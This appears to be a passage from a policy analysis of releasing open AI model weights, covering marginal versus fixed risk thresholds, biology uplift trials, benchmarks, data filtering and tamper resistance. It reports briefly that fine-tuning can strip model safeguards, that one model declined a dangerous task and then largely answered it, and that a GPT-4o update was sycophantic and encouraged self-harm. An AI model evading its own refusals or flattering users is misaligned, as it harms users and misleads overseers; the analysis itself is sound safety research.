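Some industries also have absolute limits on risk. Ziosi and colleagues cite the American aviation rule that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable, and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Under limits like these, an industry can't use a series of favourable comparisons to justify a level of risk that its regulator regards as intolerable. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead.

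The closest parallel to a redundant model may be research on dangerous viruses. If several laboratories already work with a virus, people sometimes consider the risk from one more laboratory fairly low, but this reasoning would not apply to a new pathogen. Williams and colleagues mention this as a rare field where such reasoning occurs, but point out that outside regulators oversee the laboratories strictly. AI companies judge for themselves how the risks of their models compare with those of existing ones.

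Their asbestos example concerns blame. A worker spends time at five mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each company can truthfully say that the worker would have fallen ill even without its mine. But the five companies can't all use that argument together, and courts in some jurisdictions would hold each one liable. The analogy fits best where several models contribute to one injury, as when people use more than one model to make sexual images of the same victim. It fits less well if an attacker used one identifiable model and the others were merely available.

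A company may also be in a weaker legal position if it guarded against a danger and later relaxed its safeguards because a competitor had, since it could hardly claim that the harm was unforeseeable. OpenAI might face that difficulty if it published GPT-5 after treating the model as High in biology. The brief does not attempt a full legal analysis, so this is only a reason to consult a lawyer.

### What a later developer's restraint achieves

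Defenders of the comparison test can accept that small increases in risk add up and still ask what one company should do about it. If Kite is already public, keeping Heron closed won't take Kite away from anybody who has it. Kapoor and colleagues expected marginal risk to change as models and defences changed, and never claimed it would stay low. Tse and colleagues, who also compare models, want developers to periodically review whether the cumulative trend calls for a different threshold.

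An exchange on the forum LessWrong shows how little one company's withdrawal can achieve. In *marginal risk is bs*, a post attacking the use of marginal risk to justify dangerous work, the author objects to the way the concept has become institutionalised. One argument in the discussion is that there are only three to ten frontier developers, so each should account for between a third and a tenth of the total risk. The reply imagines three developers, each with an 80% chance of building an AI capable of killing everyone and a 10% chance of having aligned it well enough by then. Everyone's fate depends on whichever AI reaches that level first. On those numbers, the chance of catastrophe is:

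- with one developer, 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%
- with two, 0.9 × (1 − 0.2²) = 86.4%
- with three, 0.9 × (1 − 0.2³) ≈ 89.3%

If one of the three withdrew, the risk would fall by only about 3 percentage points out of 89. The same is true of each of the others, so the three contributions total less than 9 points. The comparison correctly predicts the effect of one withdrawal, but it leaves no one responsible for most of the risk, as in the asbestos case.

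For open weights, this suggests focusing mostly on releases that give the public a new dangerous ability, whether the model is new or old, and on rules that bind every developer. A regulator could cap the total increase in risk. With a 20% cap in the opening example, the first six companies could publish but the seventh could not, because 1.03⁶ ≈ 1.19 and 1.03⁷ ≈ 1.23. The seventh could fairly complain that its model adds the same 3% as the first. The cap would also encourage companies to publish early, before others used up the allowance, so a regulator might do better to limit dangerous ability itself.

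### Reporting both baselines

If companies reported both figures, Heron's would be 20 percentage points above the tools of 2021 and 10 points below Kite. People who favour the comparison test could see that Heron offers nothing to a misuser who already has Kite, and people who favour a fixed limit could see that it is far more helpful than anything available in 2021. A duty to report would also avoid most of the Frontier Model Forum's objection to fixed baselines, because a careful developer could publish the larger number without stopping work while its rivals continued.

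The two figures would show a gradual rise in risk, but not how much is too much. In the opening example, the tenth company could report increases of 3% and 34% and still publish its model. The larger figure wouldn't restrict releases without the limit on total risk that the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* called for.

The gains reported for individual models also can't be added together to get a total. Kite is 30 points better than the tools of 2021 and Heron is 20 points better, but a misuser with both doesn't gain 50 points. The gain is at least 30, and more if the models complement each other. Neither figure measures how many people would use Heron, so reporting both would provide no information about accidents. Companies would also have to agree on a starting date, since OpenAI uses 2021 for biology and Anthropic used 2023.

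Ziosi and colleagues list as an open problem how to measure risk in a way that allows comparison and captures accumulation across the whole ecosystem. They class this as a shortcoming in implementation, which seems optimistic while developers can't agree on a baseline. No single company is well placed to add up the effects of everyone's releases, and Williams and colleagues think an unnoticed rise in risk is especially plausible if no regulator or other body monitors the total. AISI and CAISI already test leading open models, so they could compare the best available one with a fixed starting point each time a new model took the lead. A company with an old model to publish would then know how far the capabilities available to the public had already risen and whether its own model would raise them further.

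## Whether dangerous capability can be measured before weights are released

A fixed capability limit is only as reliable as the test used to decide whether a model exceeds it. The most direct test would be to give the model to people who want to make a weapon and count how many succeed. Nobody can do that, so developers use substitutes, each of which misses part of what the direct test would measure.

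### From a test score to real harm

The cheapest indirect way to measure dangerous capability before release is to give the model an exam. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions, mostly about why laboratory experiments go wrong. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that leading virologists who took portions of it averaged 22%, novices helped by language models scored 28%, and recent models working alone scored between 55% and 61%. In April 2026 SecureBio, the nonprofit that wrote the exam, tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 on it, and the model outscored every expert who had taken it.

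Exams were more useful for safety decisions when models did worse than experts, because a low score was a reason to think that a model couldn't replace an expert. A high score doesn't prove that it can. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many benchmark tasks no longer give any information about what newer models can do. Recent gains were concentrated in the difficult tasks, which the researchers think are the ones relevant to real risks.

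Exams that ask for one answer at a time don't test whether a model can produce a complete, working plan for a laboratory project. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests models on molecular cloning, the routine work of assembling pieces of DNA. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model tested, produced an acceptable protocol on 27% of the tasks that asked for one. It usually failed because it omitted checks that an experienced biologist makes routinely, and rarely because it lacked basic knowledge.

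More capability is lost when a person has to use the model. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of biology tasks to do on a computer. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. But the models alone often did better than the novices using them.

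Someone then has to do the laboratory work, and a real attacker must also want to cause harm, obtain materials and avoid attention. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters how a trial result would relate to real outbreaks. They thought that a finding of fivefold uplift in the laboratory would go with a doubled chance of a human-caused outbreak. This is only a judgement, but there is hardly any other evidence on how laboratory uplift relates to real outbreaks.

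### The trial by Hong and colleagues

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of novices in a physical laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks that model how someone would build a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a type that researchers use to carry genes into cells and that isn't known to cause disease.

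The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to a group that could use the internet and any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, and 76 to a group that could use only the internet. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology. Participants had to choose their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

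The main measure, which the researchers registered in advance, was whether a participant completed the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with models (5.2%) did so, compared with five people without models (6.6%).

The group with models did better on some other measures. In cell culture, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. They also succeeded about six days sooner, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers pooled the five tasks in a further analysis. They estimated that having models made people 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a moderate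 hindrance to more than a doubling.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rate they saw, they calculate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12.4%. By the standard formula for a one-sided test, an 80% chance of detecting that increase would require roughly 310 people in each group, four times as many as the trial had.

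A worked example shows how much such a result should change someone's mind. Suppose a person thinks there is a 35% chance that a model doubles a novice's odds, which is the chance Greenblatt gave of OpenAI's o3 having crossed Anthropic's weapons threshold. Otherwise, the person thinks, the model has no effect. A trial with 36% power finds nothing significant 64% of the time if the model helps, and 95% of the time if it doesn't. After such a finding, the chance that the model helps is

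(0.35 × 0.64) ÷ (0.35 × 0.64 + 0.65 × 0.95) ≈ 27%.

With four times as many participants, the same finding would have lowered the chance to about 10%. The actual counts are a little more reassuring than this calculation suggests, because the group with models did no better on the main measure. However, that group's gains on intermediate steps are a reason for more concern.

The trial therefore doesn't establish whether the models are safe or dangerous. Its results also can't be attributed to any single model, because participants could switch freely between o3, Claude Opus 4 and the others, and GPT-5 became available on the 28th day. Models like these are now old enough that people might want their weights released, but a developer can't use the trial to show that its own model was harmless.

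The conditions were easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, separated the work into discrete tasks and simplified the cloning. But participants had only four hours' training in using language models, and 40% of those with models never uploaded an image for help. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

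The results give some support to both sides of the disagreement over how much laboratory inexperience protects the public. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) warns against relying on inexperience as a safeguard, because the simplest route to misuse needs only foundational skills. More than half of the internet group learned to grow human cells, far more than the researchers expected. But only about one person in fifteen completed all three core tasks, even with everything provided.

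### What went wrong with the cloning

In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed notebooks and chat transcripts from the group with access to models. Their reanalysis suggests that manual skill was not the participants' only problem. In the cloning task, participants had to choose the right DNA fragments and the right method before assembling anything.

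The trial recorded 56 of these participants as requesting the correct fragments, but only 12 as producing the correct DNA. Poor laboratory skill does not explain the whole gap, because many had requested both correct and incorrect fragments and then used the incorrect ones. According to the reanalysis, only 29 people began the hands-on work with a plan that could succeed. The success rate at that stage could therefore have been as high as 41% (12 of 29), compared with the 21% implied by the original coding. The researchers concede that nobody can know how the others would have done with a correct plan.

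They attribute part of the failure to bad advice from the models, and say that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. If so, a new trial might find more uplift. GPT-6 Astra's low score in *BenchBench-Cloning* is a reason to be cautious about expecting this, since a model can choose the right fragments and still get the rest of the plan wrong. No comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models seems to have appeared, so the best evidence from human participants is more than a year old. That evidence is still relevant to whether older models should be released, because it is better evidence about them than about new ones.

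### Classifying a model before the answer is known

Developers can't wait for evidence of this kind before each launch. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 before it knew whether the model had crossed the company's weapons threshold. Hong and colleagues published the results of their trial, which included that model, nine months later. OpenAI took a similar precaution when it rated GPT-5's reasoning version High. Google also strengthened its precautions in 2025, according to Hindustan Times.

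One of the trial's co-authors, writing for METR (2026), says companies typically have a few days to a few weeks between the end of training and planned deployment. Four new frontier models came out while his trial was running. He proposes large trials about every six months, with quicker benchmark tests in between. If a trial then shows that a closed model's safeguards are too weak, its developer can tighten them. He says this doesn't work for releases that nobody can roll back, including all open-weight releases.

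For a closed service, an unnecessary precaution does fairly little harm. Filters irritate some scientists with legitimate questions, but everyone else can keep using the model. *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* (2026) relays an argument that missing a biological danger does vastly more harm than a false alarm, so waiting for certainty can also be harmful. This is a good reason to act on a suspicion, but it is harder to apply when the precaution is to keep weights closed for good, because a false alarm then deprives people of all the benefits of an open model.

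Whether a precautionary classification should bar a later release depends on how the two mistakes compare. Suppose that publishing a dangerous model would do 50 times as much harm as withholding a harmless one. A developer who wants the best result on average should publish only if the chance of danger is below

1 ÷ (1 + 50) ≈ 2%.

Both the 27% left by the small trial in the earlier example and the 10% left by the larger one would be too high. If people could already download a nearly equivalent model, wrongly publishing would do less additional harm. If that harm were five times the harm of wrongly withholding, the cut-off would be about 17%, and the larger trial would be enough. The comparison test can therefore affect how much evidence a developer needs, even if it doesn't settle the matter. Someone committed to a strict fixed limit would reject that adjustment, for fear that each release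 would lower the standard for the next one.

A precautionary classification reflects what the developer didn't know, so it should be open to revision when the developer knows more. But waiting or launching a better model doesn't show what the old one can do. A company that wants to lift the classification needs to run new worst-case tests on the model without its safeguards, like those OpenAI ran on gpt-oss. It should also say beforehand which result would clear the model, so that it can't keep testing until it gets the answer it wants.

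Old models are unusually well suited to testing because no launch date is approaching, so the company has time for a proper trial. Hong and colleagues' trial cost $1.9 million and occupied a team of four for more than a year. According to METR, most of the costs are fixed, and adding another model for participants to use is straightforward. A company may be right that it can't afford a trial for a retired model, but without one it has no grounds for declaring its earlier suspicion unfounded.

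### Ability that grows after publication

Even a good test before release measures what a model can do with the tools and knowledge available at the time. What people can do with the same weights changes after that.

People can train a published model further on specialist data that the developer didn't use, or connect it to better software. The METR post notes that third parties may need months to build tools that make a model more useful. Hong and colleagues mention a newer system, Biomni Lab, that uses specialised biological training to reduce errors in sequence analysis and protocols. Users also improve, and novices with years of experience using language models will probably ask better questions than the participants in 2025 did.

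Cheaper computing lets people run a model more often. In *BenchBench-Cloning*, GPT-6 Astra's pass rate on protocols was 27%, but with ten attempts at each task it solved 36 of 50 (72%) at least once. If the cost of running a model halved every year, a budget that pays for one attempt today would pay for ten in about three years and four months. The user would still have to recognise the good attempt. A novice usually can't, but a newer model might be able to check an older one's work.

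These are reasons to expect a model's dangerous abilities to grow after release, but nobody seems to have measured how far they have risen in a particular open model. A developer can allow for this growth by requiring the model to pass the tests with a margin. The retesting that Tse and colleagues recommend can cover the developer's own changes to a model, but not software that others later build around it.

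Supporters of the comparison test can fairly reply that the same tools and cheaper chips will also improve other open models, and that most people will move to newer ones. Gains in an old model's capability matter less if better models are available by then, and more if the old model is unusually cheap to run or unusually good at one dangerous task. Under a fixed limit, a model released just below the limit could later exceed it.

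### A retired flagship and a model built to be open

A developer that wants to offer open weights can publish an old flagship or train a new model for the purpose. The flagship has a longer record of use, and two years of use can expose faults that no one would have thought to test for. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that OpenAI withdrew an update of GPT-4o in April 2025 after outsiders found that it was excessively sycophantic and encouraged self-harm.

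The record is much less informative about deliberate misuse, because people were using the model with its safeguards on. A terrorist who got a refusal and gave up leaves no evidence of what the model would have told him without them. The developer can fill part of that gap by testing a helpful-only version. A flagship is also likely to be large, and research that Tse and colleagues cite found that removing safeguards increases dangerous capability more in larger models.

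The developer of a purpose-built model can remove dangerous material from the training data before the model learns it, which is no longer possible for a flagship that has already been trained. Tse and colleagues consider this one of the most durable defences. In the 2025 studies they cite, models trained on filtered data resisted malicious fine-tuning far better than models that developers had tried to repair after training, and did no worse on unrelated tasks. One filtering method used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, according to Casper and colleagues, although it also removed many harmless documents.

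OpenAI's filtering of biology data for gpt-oss had no clear effect, and Casper and colleagues suspect that success depends on the details. The evidence they review suggests that filtering works better for removing whole scientific fields than for removing niche topics or preventing behaviour such as toxicity. It is unclear whether filtering can limit hacking, since attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. A filtered model can also still use dangerous information it is given, so a search tool or the right papers in its prompt could supply some of what was filtered out.

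An old flagship model may have been trained without such filtering. Its developer could retrain it on filtered data, but that would produce a new model, which scientists could not use to repeat experiments on the old one.

The remaining approach is tamper resistance, which means changing a finished model so that people can't easily restore the abilities or behaviour its developer has suppressed. The results are much weaker. According to work that Tse and colleagues cite, a few steps of fine-tuning can often undo current methods, and an attacker doesn't need to collect harmful examples because the model can be made to write them. Tse and colleagues add that tests can make these defences look more durable than they are. Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make undoing them require substantial resources. That deters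 novices only until someone shares a modified copy that they can use.

A newer approach, published on Anthropic's alignment blog in July 2026, keeps selected abilities in separate modules during training and leaves those modules out of the release. A company could then sell the full version with safeguards and publish the weights of the reduced one. Researchers have shown this only at small scale. Developers would also have to plan for it before training, so it might help with the flagship models of 2028 but not with GPT-5.

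On this evidence, a purpose-built model is the safer way to provide open weights at a given level of general ability. But it can't replace a specific old model for people who need that model for research or, like the GPT-4o petitioners, for company.

### Whether comparison is easier to measure

Supporters of the comparison test can argue that it avoids most of the difficulty of translating exam scores into harm. A developer doesn't need to know how many deaths correspond to a score of 50% on a virology exam. If its model and an open rival are equally useful to someone who wants to misuse them, the release adds little risk, however much harm either model could enable.

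They cancel only if equal scores mean equal usefulness. When two models both score near the top of an exam, the exam can't show which is better, and models with the same score may differ in how well they complete a whole project. Human trials don't solve this problem, because detecting a small difference takes more people than detecting a large one. If 12% of novices succeed with one model and 15% with another, detecting that difference would take about 1,600 people in each group, by the same formula as before.

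The developer also has to test somebody else's model, and if that model is closed, its safeguards interfere with the test. When SecureBio compared the pre-release GPT-5.5 with other models on questions about dangerous human pathogens, Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of the questions but scored higher than GPT-5.5 on those it answered. GPT-5.4, which refused 35%, also scored higher. Suppose a model refuses 90 questions out of 100 and gets seven of the other ten right. Its score is 7% if refusals count as failures and 70% if they are excluded. Neither figure measures what the model could do without refusals, which only its developer can readily find out.

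Counting refusals can also understate how helpful a model is. The pre-release GPT-5.5 sometimes declined a task and then offered an "alternative" that largely answered it.

These problems don't arise with open rival models, because the developer can remove their refusals before testing them. Comparison is therefore easier than applying a fixed limit when the rival is open and clearly better at the dangerous task, which is a common case. If the rival is closed or only slightly better, the developer has to make two uncertain measurements instead of one, and also faces the difficulties of judging a competitor that Williams and colleagues described.
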